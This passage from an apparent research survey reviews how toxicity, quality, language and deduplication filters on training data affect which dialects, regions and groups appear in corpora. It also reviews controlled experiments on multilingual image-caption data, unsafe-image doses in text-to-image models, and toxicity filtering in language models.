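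Different toxicity filters flag quite different text. Only 35.8 percent of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged were also flagged by profanity-check, a classifier that developers used on another large corpus, the Pile, so auditing one toxicity filter is little help in judging another. Most developers also do not publish enough for anyone to audit their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found few that released the filtering code.

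Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues extended the work to transgender people and world regions in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026). They tested four filters and three guardrails, models that screen a deployed chatbot's inputs and outputs. C4's word list flagged 76.8 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4 percent of sentences mentioning women, 47.3 percent of those mentioning men, and 99.3 percent of those mentioning Central America.

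Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they are not removal rates for ordinary text. This can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the word list flags ten about each. A toxicity classifier flags another ten about the first group and none about the second. The word list's rate is then 10 out of 20, or 50 percent, for the first group and 10 out of 10, or 100 percent, for the second. The second group's rate is twice as high, even though the word list flags sentences about both groups equally often and the classifier flags fewer about the second.

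The 99.3 percent for Central America is the word list's share of the sentences that at least one filter flagged, not the share of all text about Central America that was removed. The comparison between transgender and cisgender people has the same problem, and these figures therefore cannot be used in the ratio rule. The other filters also do not show the same pattern. The slur list flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5 against 5.7 percent), as did the Dolma classifier (20.5 against 23.0 percent).

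The guardrails also flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1 percent of transgender mentions and 21.5 percent of cisgender mentions. The difference could come from what the sentences were about rather than from the word "transgender" itself, because the sentences came from the same pre-flagged set, in which more of the transgender mentions contained a word from C4's sexual vocabulary list.

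Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that a filter had flagged, including a description of how doctors examine warts, which the Dolma classifier had marked as toxic. But the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, where mistakes are most likely. The result therefore shows that such mistakes are easy to find, but 88.5 percent can't be taken as the share of all filtered text that is harmless.

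### What quality filters count as quality

A quality filter learns what to keep from reference texts chosen as examples of good writing, often Wikipedia articles or pages that Reddit users have linked to. OpenAI used such a filter for GPT-3. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) ran a version of it on high school newspaper articles and found that it favoured larger schools and those in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. School newspapers suit this audit well because the articles are all of roughly the same kind and the auditor can look up facts about the school's area instead of guessing at the writer's identity.

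*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examines whose pages filters remove from web data, using the "about" pages on which website owners describe themselves. Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million sites with such pages, extracted the owners' topics, occupations and countries, and then applied ten filters to another page from each site. They chose not to look at race or gender, which people rarely state on these pages.

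For the filters that produce a score, they simulated two policies: dropping the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, and keeping only the highest-scoring tenth. If scores were unrelated to occupation, every occupation would lose about 10 percent of its pages under the lenient policy and keep about 10 percent under the strict one, but the actual results were far from that.

| Reference texts | Kept most often under the strict policy | Lost most often under the lenient policy |
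|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's mix of Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | Correspondents (38%), game developers (37%) | Home inspectors (33%), realtors (24%) |
| Reddit-linked pages | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%) | Home inspectors (31%), residential specialists (27%) |
| Wikipedia | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) |

The reference texts largely explain the pattern. Reddit users link to a lot of writing about games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles about musicians and prize-winners. The filters' quality scores therefore largely reflect topic. DataComp-LM's best baseline filter was trained partly on popular Reddit posts and is about as selective as the strict policy, so it probably favours some occupations just as strongly, although this audit did not include it.

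Filters do not consistently favour high-status people. Lucy and colleagues had predicted that filters would favour organisations, which can afford editors, over individuals, but nearly all the filters favoured individuals, even among pages on the same topic. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on the quality filters, but a country's economic output had no significant relationship with its pages' scores. That doesn't contradict the result for school newspapers, since a filter can favour rich districts within a country without favouring rich countries. *Who's in and who's out?* found a weak tendency in the opposite direction for occupations, with captions about prestigious jobs passing the CLIP-score filter slightly less often.

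Quality filters also affect dialect coverage. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters, including quality, toxicity and language filters, on web pages in what they call African American Language and White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American Language pages lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters with Wikipedia among their reference texts, which is odd because Wikipedia contains hardly any of this dialect.

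Page length may confound the comparison. The African American pages averaged about 510 words or word pieces and the others about 785, and Lucy and colleagues found that longer pages score higher on nearly all such filters. The results are also average scores rather than pass rates, so whether a lower average means more removals depends on the threshold a developer picks.

Counts from finished corpora suggest that quality filters can still greatly reduce the share of African American Language. Deas and colleagues classified about 0.03 percent of documents as African American Language in FineWeb, a broad corpus of filtered web pages. In FineWeb-Edu, the subset that a classifier rated educational, the share was 0.0009 percent, about a thirtieth as much. The share was about 0.01 percent in DataComp-LM's baseline dataset and 0.12 percent in RefinedWeb, which did not use such a quality classifier.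 These last two corpora also differ in other processing steps, so the quality filter does not account for the whole gap between them.

### Regional coverage

Even a filter that only checks whether a page is in English can discriminate by region. In the audit of self-described websites, one widely used language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed another English test. Lucy and colleagues found that some of the paragraphs the detectors judged not to be English were English text full of product names, personal names or local place names. Others were in another language, because the page mixed languages or offered a translation. Asia had the lowest scores on every language detector even after they adjusted for topic and length. Topic matters because sites from Asia more often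 sell equipment, and product pages score badly everywhere.

This audit probably understates the problem. Lucy and colleagues could only study pages that their first test rated at least 50% likely to be English, so the pages that such detectors misjudge most were removed before the audit began.

Dodge and colleagues found that 51.3 percent of the pages left in C4 after filtering came from servers in the United States. India had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03 percent, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a crude measure of a page's origin, since a Nigerian newspaper may well rent space on an American server, but this seems unlikely to explain a difference of three thousand to one.

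Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, have since labelled a much larger collection, the 30.9 billion documents of FineWeb and its multilingual successor. They used web addresses to assign regions to 25.6 percent of the documents. They also sorted samples of the text into 14 cultural categories, such as knowledge, values and artefacts. Across 19 world regions, every combination of region and category had at least 50 documents, which is a very low bar for a collection of this size. Finer divisions show the imbalance more clearly, with 1.33 billion documents in British English and 546 in Chichewa from Malawi.

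An earlier version of their analysis found whole regions missing, including the Caribbean, but those gaps disappeared when they analysed the full collection. The earlier version used a sample with only about a fiftieth of the English documents, and most of the text about the Caribbean was in English. Most audits of filters also use samples, which can measure a common group's share quite well and still miss a rare group altogether.

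Document counts can also make coverage look broader than it is. Al Ghussin and colleagues found that in 34 percent of the language-and-region combinations they studied, more than half the documents came from a single website. In 83 combinations, every document came from one website, typically a multilingual portal or a producer of machine-translated pages. These documents may therefore be one company's translations rather than evidence of local culture.

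FineWeb-CLaR describes only the data left after filtering, so it contains no pass rates. Testing whether FineWeb's filters caused the imbalance would require applying the same region labels to the unfiltered crawl. That should be feasible, since the labels depend only on web addresses.

### How wrong the group labels are

Nearly all these results depend on labels that software assigned, and a few of the auditors tested how accurate the labels are. In the most damaging test, Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of African American Language read 1,054 texts from C4 that the dialect model had picked out. The model was wrong more often than right, and it was least accurate where it assigned the highest probabilities. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7 percent of the texts that the model gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6 of belonging to the dialect, but in only 23 percent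 of those it gave a probability above 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

This affects how one should read the finding that C4's word list removed 42 percent of African American English. Let $q$ be the share of labelled pages that really are in the dialect. The removal rate that an auditor measures is a mixture:

$$d_{\text{measured}} = q\,d_{\text{dialect}} + (1-q)\,d_{\text{mislabelled}}$$

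Suppose that $q$, the share of pages labelled as dialect that are genuine, is 0.3. A word list could then produce a measured removal rate of 42 percent by removing none of the genuine dialect and 60 percent of the mislabelled pages, or all of the genuine dialect and 17 percent of the mislabelled pages. Unless we know how often it removes mislabelled pages, we can infer almost nothing from the measured rate about how much genuine dialect the list removes.

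Part of the trouble is that the dialect is rare. If one page in 2,000 is in the dialect, a classifier might find every one of them but also wrongly accept one in 1,000 of the other pages. Most developers would be very happy with that error rate, but two-thirds of the pages labeled as dialect would not be in the dialect.

The comparison of 16 filters has the same problem. Deas and colleagues selected its African American pages by requiring a probability of at least 0.8, but readers confirmed fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range. If the pages in the comparison's corpus are similar, many of the filters may have correctly given low scores to lists of search terms.

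Deas and colleagues have some better evidence for the dialect effect. They used software to look for 17 grammatical constructions, such as "he be driving", and all 17 became less frequent after C4's word list was applied. They also tested the 16 filters on interview transcripts, song lyrics and tweets whose sources were known in advance. Most filters favored the transcripts over the lyrics and tweets. This suggests that the filters respond at least partly to a text's style and not only to its dialect, though the test included no comparable texts by White speakers. On balance, it seems likely that C4's word list removes a disproportionate amount of African American English, but the size of the disparity is unknown.

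Face labels seem to be better. The two methods in *Who's in and who's out?* agreed on gender for 95.4 percent of the faces both had labelled. The race labels were worse, with 65 percent accuracy for Latina women in a test on held-out portraits, which are much easier to label than ordinary web images. The portrait method also uses CLIP both to label the faces and to decide which pairs pass the filter. The auditors acknowledge this and describe their results as showing how the filter treats groups as CLIP labels them. They also tried the dialect model on English captions but found its output too hard to interpret.

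Region labels based on web addresses are also unreliable. Even among the labels that Al Ghussin and colleagues rated most reliable, only 41 percent matched the page's self-declared region, where there was one, and 22 percent matched the server's location. They recommend using the labels to study corpora, not to draw conclusions about authors.

Labels based on people's descriptions of themselves are the most reliable. Lucy and colleagues checked 200 "about" pages by hand and estimated that their country labels were right for 91 percent of websites. But this method misses people who don't have a website or don't describe themselves on it. Similarly, a study that looks up names in Wikidata covers only people prominent enough to be listed there, and Wikidata has more men than women and more Westerners than people from elsewhere.

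### Why a group's pass rate is low

Even with perfect labels, a group's lower pass rate might be caused by its dialect or identity, or by something correlated with them, such as shorter pages, different topics or websites with careless captions. *Who's in and who's out?* notes that the low pass rates it finds for some groups do not show that changing only the group would change the filter's decision.

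Whether to adjust for such differences depends on the audit's purpose. The unadjusted pass rate is the right number for describing the finished dataset, since the data is gone whatever the reason. But if the aim is to fix the filter, the right repair depends on why the text was removed. In statistical models by Lucy and colleagues, topic affected a page's quality-filter score more than region did, so a developer could probably recover much of the lost regional text by rebalancing topics. For language detectors, the penalty for Asian pages persisted after adjustment, so the detector itself would need to be fixed.

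### From missing data to a worse model

None of these audits shows that a model trained on the filtered data behaves worse. Dodge and colleagues write that removing text from and about minorities will directly cause models to perform poorly on such text. This is plausible, but they did not train models to test it. A model may need a certain number of examples of a dialect rather than a certain share, in which case a larger corpus could make up for a low pass rate. Or the few hundred thousand such pages in C4 may already be too few for a model to learn from, in which case the word list made little difference.

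A higher pass rate would have increased both dialect coverage and the amount of caricature. In Deas and colleagues' study, native speakers judged that 51 percent of the C4 pages they read that contained features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were posts by companies imitating the dialect to sell things. The readers thought about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, although they hardly agreed on which ones. The proportion reinforcing stereotypes was higher before the word list was applied, so the list did remove some material that speakers of the dialect would not want a model to learn from.

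Lucy and colleagues point out that website owners may object to the use of their work for training, in which case removal benefits them.

Among these audits, the one by Dodge and colleagues comes closest to connecting data with behaviour, through a test of ethnic bias. They gave a question-answering model 294,000 questions that made it choose between people of two ethnicities, for example to say which was the bad driver. "Jewish" was among the ethnicities the model treated most favourably, and "Arab" was among those it treated least favourably. In C4, on which an earlier version of the model was trained, 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent for "Arab". Both results favour "Jewish" over "Arab", but Dodge and colleagues state that they have not shown that one caused the other. The model was also trained further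 on question-answering data, which could have introduced the bias by itself.

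## Experiments that train image models on differently filtered data

Controlled training runs can show whether a filter makes the resulting model worse, which the audits could not. For image models, researchers have varied the language of the captions, the rule for removing near-duplicates, and the share of unsafe images.

### Training with and without an English filter

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, trained models on three versions of WebLI, Google's private collection of web images and captions. The English version has only pairs with English captions, while the global version has captions in all languages. The translated version has the same images as the global one, but with every non-English caption machine-translated into English. The models are SigLIP models, which are closely related to CLIP, and each processed 10 billion pairs during training. For each version,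 they trained three models with different random seeds to tell real differences from chance.

The translated version is meant to separate the effect of the images from the effect of the caption language. The tests use English labels, so a model trained partly on Turkish captions could score lower even if its training images were more useful.

| Test (accuracy or recall, %) | English | Global | Translated |
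|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, household objects | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE, everyday objects | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| GLDv2, landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| MaRVL, concepts from five languages | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, find the caption for an image | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| COCO, find the image for a caption | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |

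Native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose MaRVL's concepts and pictures. COCO is a widely used set of captioned photographs. The Dollar Street and GeoDE figures are plain averages, whereas DataComp reports the score of the worst-performing group.

The English and translated versions differ significantly on every test in the table. Dropping the English filter without translating had a much smaller effect. The global version beat the English one by only 0.3 points on Dollar Street and 0.2 on GeoDE, which is within the uncertainty between runs. The clearest exception was landmarks, where global data helped even without translation. English-only models tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as Iran's Milad Tower for Canada's CN Tower, and global data reduced this confusion.

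The breakdown by income compares results from different data with the same model and training budget, which DataComp's own results did not. The English-only model recognised 29.9 percent of objects from homes with a monthly income of up to $200 and 62.4 percent from the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated global data, the gap was 27.4 points. The English filter therefore widens the gap, but most of the gap remains without it. With the translated data, accuracy rose for Africa and South America and fell for North America and Europe. On MaRVL, results improved for Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin and stayed about the same for Tamil and Swahili.

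Pouget and colleagues also tested what the models had learned about places. They froze each model's image encoder and trained a simple classifier to guess a photograph's country, using ten training examples per country. On GeoDE, the classifier was right 16.4 percent of the time with the English-only model and about 26 percent with either of the others. Translation makes no difference here because the test involves no text. The gap is good evidence that models learn something from global images that they don't learn from English-only ones, but I wouldn't want a benchmark to reward this skill, since locating strangers' photographs is also a privacy risk.

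### Why the usual tests favour English data

Most ImageNet pictures come from a few Western countries, and COCO has nearly the same mix. When the training budget is fixed, adding a photograph of a kitchen in Jakarta means dropping another photograph, often one from a Western country. ImageNet accuracy reflects the loss of the Western photograph but hardly any of the gain from the Indonesian one. A developer who picks filters by ImageNet and COCO scores will therefore tend to pick an English filter, even without meaning to. DataComp's average has the same problem even though it includes Dollar Street, because the five-point loss on COCO would cancel even a five-point gain for the poorest households.

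Adding more languages to a benchmark doesn't necessarily make it a better test of cultural diversity. XM3600 has 3,600 photographs with captions by native speakers of 36 languages, but Pouget and colleagues found no significant differences between their models on it when they gave them all English captions or English translations. Many of the non-Western photographs seem to have been taken by tourists, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world show cars.

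The two goals usually compete, but a gain in one does not always bring an equal loss in the other. A model trained only on English data scored 70.4 percent on ImageNet and 43.8 percent on landmarks. Mixing in translated global data for one-sixth of the training gave 70.3 and 46.4 percent. This achieved nearly half of the landmark gain with no measurable loss on ImageNet. Training on translated data first and switching to English for the last sixth gave similar results (70.3 and 45.9). Reversing that order lowered ImageNet accuracy to 68.5 percent.

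### Translated captions in DataComp

Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) tested whether non-English data could raise scores on English tests in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*. They took DataComp's pool of 128 million image-caption pairs and translated all the captions into English. Then they ranked the pairs with a CLIP-like model built for filtering and trained on the highest-ranked ones, using the benchmark's usual budget of 128 million training examples.

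| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, English captions only | 16.0M | 28.3% | 66.6% | 0.327 |
| Filtered, original captions | 25.6M | 31.6% | 68.8% | 0.350 |
| Same images, captions then translated | 25.6M | 30.4% | 66.8% | 0.331 |
| Captions translated, then filtered | 25.6M | 32.9% | 70.9% | 0.359 |
| Filtered original and filtered translated together | 51.2M | 33.6% | 72.5% | 0.361 |

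In the third row, the important control, translating the captions of images the filter had already chosen made the model worse, probably because the translations were often clumsy, so the benefit came from filtering again after translation. English pairs dominate the top of the ranking when the filter scores original captions, but translated non-English pairs are the majority when it scores translations, and about a third of the selected images change. The filter had been discarding useful images because its scoring model handled their non-English captions poorly, which is consistent with the low pass rates auditors found for non-English text.

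Diversity and capability did not conflict here. With the same degree of filtering, translated captions improved performance on 28 of the 38 tasks. Accuracy on GeoDE rose in all six regions, with the largest gain in Africa (5.5 points). But very few captions were in African languages, and Europe had the second-largest gain, so the language of a caption is only a loose guide to which regions will benefit.

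English-only data most likely won on ImageNet in one study and lost in the other because the two groups had different amounts of good English data. WebLI is a huge collection, while Nguyen and colleagues' best English-only set had 16 million pairs, which the model had to go through eight times. With that much repetition, a new image with a translated caption is probably more useful than another pass over a familiar one. The results of longer training fit this explanation. With ten times as many steps, the combined dataset's lead over the filtered original captions grew from 2.0 to 4.2 points on ImageNet. Neither group tested the explanation directly.

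The results also partly hold when developers filter for quality. Pouget and colleagues repeated their comparison on a billion pairs with a filter that removed about 60 percent of the data. Training on translated data still scored 2.2 points higher on Dollar Street, and its ImageNet deficit shrank to 0.6 points, but its lead on GeoDE disappeared. The smaller amount of training data could account for some of these changes.

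*Data as Foundation* (Nguyen, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes the DataComp work, concludes that aggressive filters overfit to existing benchmarks. Adding more languages does not supply everything that web captions lack. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tested the translated-caption model on kinds of reasoning that captions rarely spell out, such as reasoning about time and negation. That model did worse than one trained on English captions from LAION, another collection. The paper's explanation is that speakers of every language leave the same things out. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't controlled because the two training sets differ in more than language.

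### Worldwide training at larger scale

In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained on untranslated captions in over 300 languages. Their filter keeps image-caption pairs whose captions mention a concept from a list drawn from Wikipedia and a multilingual dictionary. It also limits how often common concepts such as "cat" appear, so that they don't crowd out rarer ones. Each language has its own list and limit.

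In trials with a small model, training on English-only data gave 67.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Pooling all languages under one list and one limit reduced this to 62.1 percent, while using separate lists and limits for each language raised it to 64.7 percent. A benchmark entrant who tried only the pooled version would overestimate the accuracy lost by using worldwide data by a factor of about two.

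The main experiments used two larger models.

| Model | Data | Pairs seen | ImageNet | Dollar Street | GLDv2 | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | English | 13 billion | 79.5% | | | |
| ViT-L/14 | Worldwide | 29 billion | 78.8% | | | |
| ViT-H/14 (larger) | English | 13 billion | 80.4% | 37.2% | 52.8% | 93.4% |
| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5% | 37.2% | 65.8% | 94.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3% | 37.9% | 69.0% | 93.4% |

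With the larger model and 2.3 times as much training, worldwide data gave better ImageNet results than English data. In a web summary of the project, Meta (2025) attributes this mainly to the larger model's capacity. The longer training was also necessary, since the same model with 13 billion pairs scored 0.9 points lower than the English-only one. Chuang and colleagues trained longer to keep the number of English pairs constant, which was sensible. But they report no English-only model with 29 billion pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from worldwide data and how much from extra training.

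The large improvement in diversity was in landmark recognition, where accuracy rose by 13 points even with equal training. Scores on Dollar Street and GeoDE changed by less than a point, and there is no breakdown by income. Pouget and colleagues found the same pattern with untranslated captions. Training on worldwide data clearly helps a model recognize famous places. The evidence that it helps with ordinary objects in poor homes is weaker and comes mostly from the experiments with translated captions.

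In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found that scores on common Western tests level off as training data reaches 100 billion image-text pairs, while scores on tests of cultural diversity keep improving. A developer who stopped adding data when ImageNet scores stopped improving would miss those gains. They also observed that filtering a dataset of this kind with CLIP may make it less culturally diverse.

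The conflict between English and worldwide data now seems avoidable for developers who can train a large model for a long time. The conflict remains for smaller models and fixed budgets, and a curation benchmark fixes the budget by design. *SEA-CLIP-Tiny* (2026), a small model for Southeast Asian languages, still relies on a mixture of regional data, which improved its multilingual retrieval, and general English data, which preserved its broader recognition.

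Many recent models are still close to English-only. *Clipstral* (2026) compares image-text models on XM3600 by how often they rank the right match first. TIPSv2-L scored 60.1 percent in English but averaged 3.7 percent in 35 other languages. Clipstral itself scored 57.8 percent in English and averaged 59.7 percent in the others, so a model can retrieve well in many languages without losing much accuracy in English. Given what Pouget and colleagues found about XM3600's photographs, these scores are little evidence of how well the models recognise things from other cultures.

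### Which near-duplicates to keep

Deduplication can change who appears in a dataset. SemDeDup, a widely studied method, removes images with nearly the same meaning as well as exact copies. It uses CLIP to group similar images into clusters. Within a cluster, images above a similarity threshold count as duplicates, and SemDeDup keeps the one furthest from the cluster's centre. Photographs of a male doctor and a female doctor in similar corridors can count as duplicates, so this rule may determine which of the two stays in the dataset.

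Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, changed only the choice of which duplicate to keep. They wrote captions for 110 combinations of attributes such as age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity, and had CLIP turn these into "prototypes" that it can compare with images. FairDeDup keeps track of how well the images it has kept so far in each cluster match each prototype. Let $K$ be the set of kept images, $P_c$ the prototype for group $c$, and $N$ the next set of duplicates. The method finds the group with the weakest match so far and keeps the duplicate that most resembles it:

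$$c^* = \arg\min_c \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{x \in K} \text{sim}(x, P_c), \qquad x^* = \arg\max_{x \in N} \text{sim}(x, P_{c^*})$$

FairDeDup does this separately in each cluster. Otherwise, it could make up for a lack of female doctors by keeping extra female nurses, which would balance the totals but strengthen the stereotype.

Slyman and colleagues trained one CLIP model on LAION-400M, a public collection of image-caption pairs, and one on each half-sized version that the two methods produced. They then tested for bias in two ways. FACET has photographs of people in 52 classes, mostly occupations. The measure is the gap between two groups in how often the model recognises the class correctly. On FairFace, they searched for images with captions such as "a photo of a smart person" and looked at the top thousand results. For each group, skew is

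$$\text{skew} = \ln\frac{\text{share of the results}}{\text{share of the dataset}}$$

and MaxSkew is the value for the most over-represented group. A MaxSkew of 0.15 means that this group appears about 16 percent more often than it should. Lower is better in every row below except the first.

| Measure | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, top five guesses | 89.9% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
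| FACET gap by gender, average class | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| FACET gap by gender, worst class | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| FACET gap by skin tone, average class | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| FACET gap by skin tone, worst class | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| FACET gap, middle-aged and younger, average class | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| FACET gap, middle-aged and older, average class | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| FairFace MaxSkew, gender | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
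| FairFace MaxSkew, race | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| FairFace MaxSkew, age | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |

The ImageNet results do not reflect the differences in the rows below them. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on every measure of gender, race and skin tone in the table, but its results for age were mixed. On FairFace, the most over-represented age group had a larger advantage with FairDeDup than with SemDeDup, while the most under-represented group had a smaller disadvantage.

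The comparison between SemDeDup and FairDeDup is the best controlled, because both models trained on the same number of images for the same number of steps. The full-data model made the same number of passes over twice as much data, so it trained for about twice as many steps. Some of the apparent harm from SemDeDup could therefore come from less training. Each dataset also has only one model, so differences as small as 11.3 versus 10.9 may well be due to chance.

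Slyman and colleagues also measured the effect on the data without training a model, by running both methods on FACET's images, which already have group labels. People who were not labelled as men made up 32.9 percent of the original data, 31.9 percent after SemDeDup and 32.3 percent after FairDeDup. These shifts were consistent over ten repetitions but very small. Either small changes in balance have surprisingly large effects on the worst-case gaps, or some of the differences between the trained models are noise. Repeating the training runs would show which explanation is correct.

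FairDeDup depends on how CLIP represents each group, including any stereotypes CLIP has learned. It also can't restore balance if the clustering has put male and female dancers into separate clusters.

### Doses of unsafe images

Safety filters on image data have a more direct purpose, which is to stop a model from producing violent or sexual pictures. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested how well such filtering works for text-to-image models. They started with 7.94 million AI-generated images, of which a safety classifier flagged 1.2 percent as unsafe. They removed all the flagged images for one training set, and duplicated them to raise the unsafe share to 5 and 9.6 percent in two others. The main model had 1.2 billion parameters. Each trained model produced images for 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

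Friedrich and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on about 3,100 attractive images, all of them safe according to four classifiers, and repeated the test.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs before fine-tuning | Unsafe outputs after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

More unsafe training images led to more unsafe outputs, with most of the increase at low doses. Three other safety classifiers gave different absolute rates but ranked the models trained on 0, 1.2 and 5 percent unsafe images in the same order. The effect appeared only on prompts for unsafe content, while about 1 percent of outputs from harmless prompts were flagged at every dose. Tripling the model's size to 3.6 billion parameters made little difference, with unsafe output rates of 16.3 percent at the zero dose and 19.7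 percent at the 1.2 percent dose.

The share of unsafe images seems to matter more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6 percent unsafe outputs in a dataset of 8 million and 26.2 percent in a dataset of 1 million. But every model was trained on 25.6 million examples in total, so each unsafe image was repeated about eight times as often with the smaller dataset, which may help explain the gap. To separate share from exposure, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model on data with 0.6 percent unsafe images for twice as long. Its rate of unsafe outputs hardly changed, from 18.4 to 18.8 percent, while a 1.2 percent share with the normal amount of training gave 20.0 percent on the same prompts. With 4,000 prompts and a single model at the 0.6 percent share, the difference between 18.8 and 20.0 percent is only suggestive.

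Removing the unsafe images had no measurable effect on image quality. The usual measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better, was 28.1 with no unsafe images in the training data and 27.9 with 1.2 percent. A benchmark that ranked datasets by image quality alone would therefore give entrants no reason to do this filtering. The result may not hold for harsher filters, such as the one DataComp's organisers used to remove 19 percent of their image-text pairs.

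The rate of unsafe outputs was still 16.6 percent at zero dose. Unsafe images that the filter missed explain only a little of this, since the rate was 13.6 percent even when Friedrich and colleagues kept only the images that all four classifiers labeled safe. With real web photographs filtered by the original classifier, it was 23.1 percent. The model can apparently combine harmless things it has learned into something harmful. Replacing the part that processes the prompt with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to ignore unsafe concepts, lowered the rate from 16.6 to 9.6 percent, a larger reduction than removing the unsafe images had achieved.

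Filtering also works better for some harms than for others. Nudity and sexual content varied most with the dose, while hate and self-harm showed no clear trend. Weapons made up 37.5 percent of the unsafe images in the original data but accounted for only 0.8 points of the 4.1-point rise between the zero and 1.2 percent doses.

Fine-tuning on safe images made every model less safe, and the zero-dose model worsened the most of the four in the table. The gap between the zero-dose and 9.6 percent models narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 points. The comparison with the 1.2 percent model is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to filter the original data, and that gap shrank from about 4 points to 1.3. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the models more capable and realistic, so they also draw unsafe scenes more convincingly. The fine-tuning was extreme, at about 1,600 passes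 over the images, but a run one-twentieth as long raised the zero-dose model's rate of unsafe images by the same 8.7 points.

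## Experiments on toxicity, quality and age filters in language models

Removing toxic text from a language model's training data makes its output less toxic, much as removing unsafe images did for image models. But it also makes the model worse at recognising toxic text, and may make it harder to detoxify later.

The main evidence comes from two sets of training runs. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, varied the filters, sources and age of the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to the training data and then tried to detoxify the resulting models.

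### Twenty-eight models

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, changing one property of the data at a time. The models are very small by current standards but within the range of sizes that DataComp-LM uses. The data came from a version of C4 not filtered by its word list and from the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include web pages, books, research papers, code and court opinions. Both corpora had already been through basic language and quality filters, so "unfiltered" below means only "without the filter under test".

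Longpre and colleagues scored documents for toxicity with Jigsaw's Perspective API, an online classifier trained on forum comments that annotators had marked as profane, insulting, threatening or hostile to an identity group. It gives each text a score from 0 to 1. They removed documents that scored above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, with lower thresholds filtering more strictly. An inverse filter removed the least toxic documents, those that scored below 0.06. They also tested C4's original word list.

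Longpre and colleagues used the quality filter from Google's PaLM language model, which scores how closely a document resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, from 0 for the closest match to 1 for the poorest. They removed documents scoring above 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 or 0.7. They also used an inverse filter, which removed the closest matches.

They then measured three outcomes:

- For toxic generation, the model continued prompts without any further training. Some prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of web excerpts that Perspective had labelled as toxic or not. The measure was the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Other prompts mentioned a gender, race or religion, and there the measure was the average share of toxic continuations. In both cases "toxic" meant a Perspective score of at least 0.5.
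- For toxicity detection, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and tested how well it separated toxic from harmless text. The four test sets cover offensive stereotypes, subtle hostility to minorities, and two rounds of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers.
- For question answering, they fine-tuned each model on one dataset and tested it on about 30, grouped by subject.

The first two outcomes each combine several tests into one score, which works out as the average relative change from the unfiltered model. If $m_k$ is the result on test $k$, then

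$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{m_k^{\text{filtered}} - m_k^{\text{unfiltered}}}{m_k^{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

A change of −50 in toxic generation therefore means the rates fell by half on average, not by 50 percentage points. The table gives the results for C4, in percent.

| Filter | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 0.95 | 98 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
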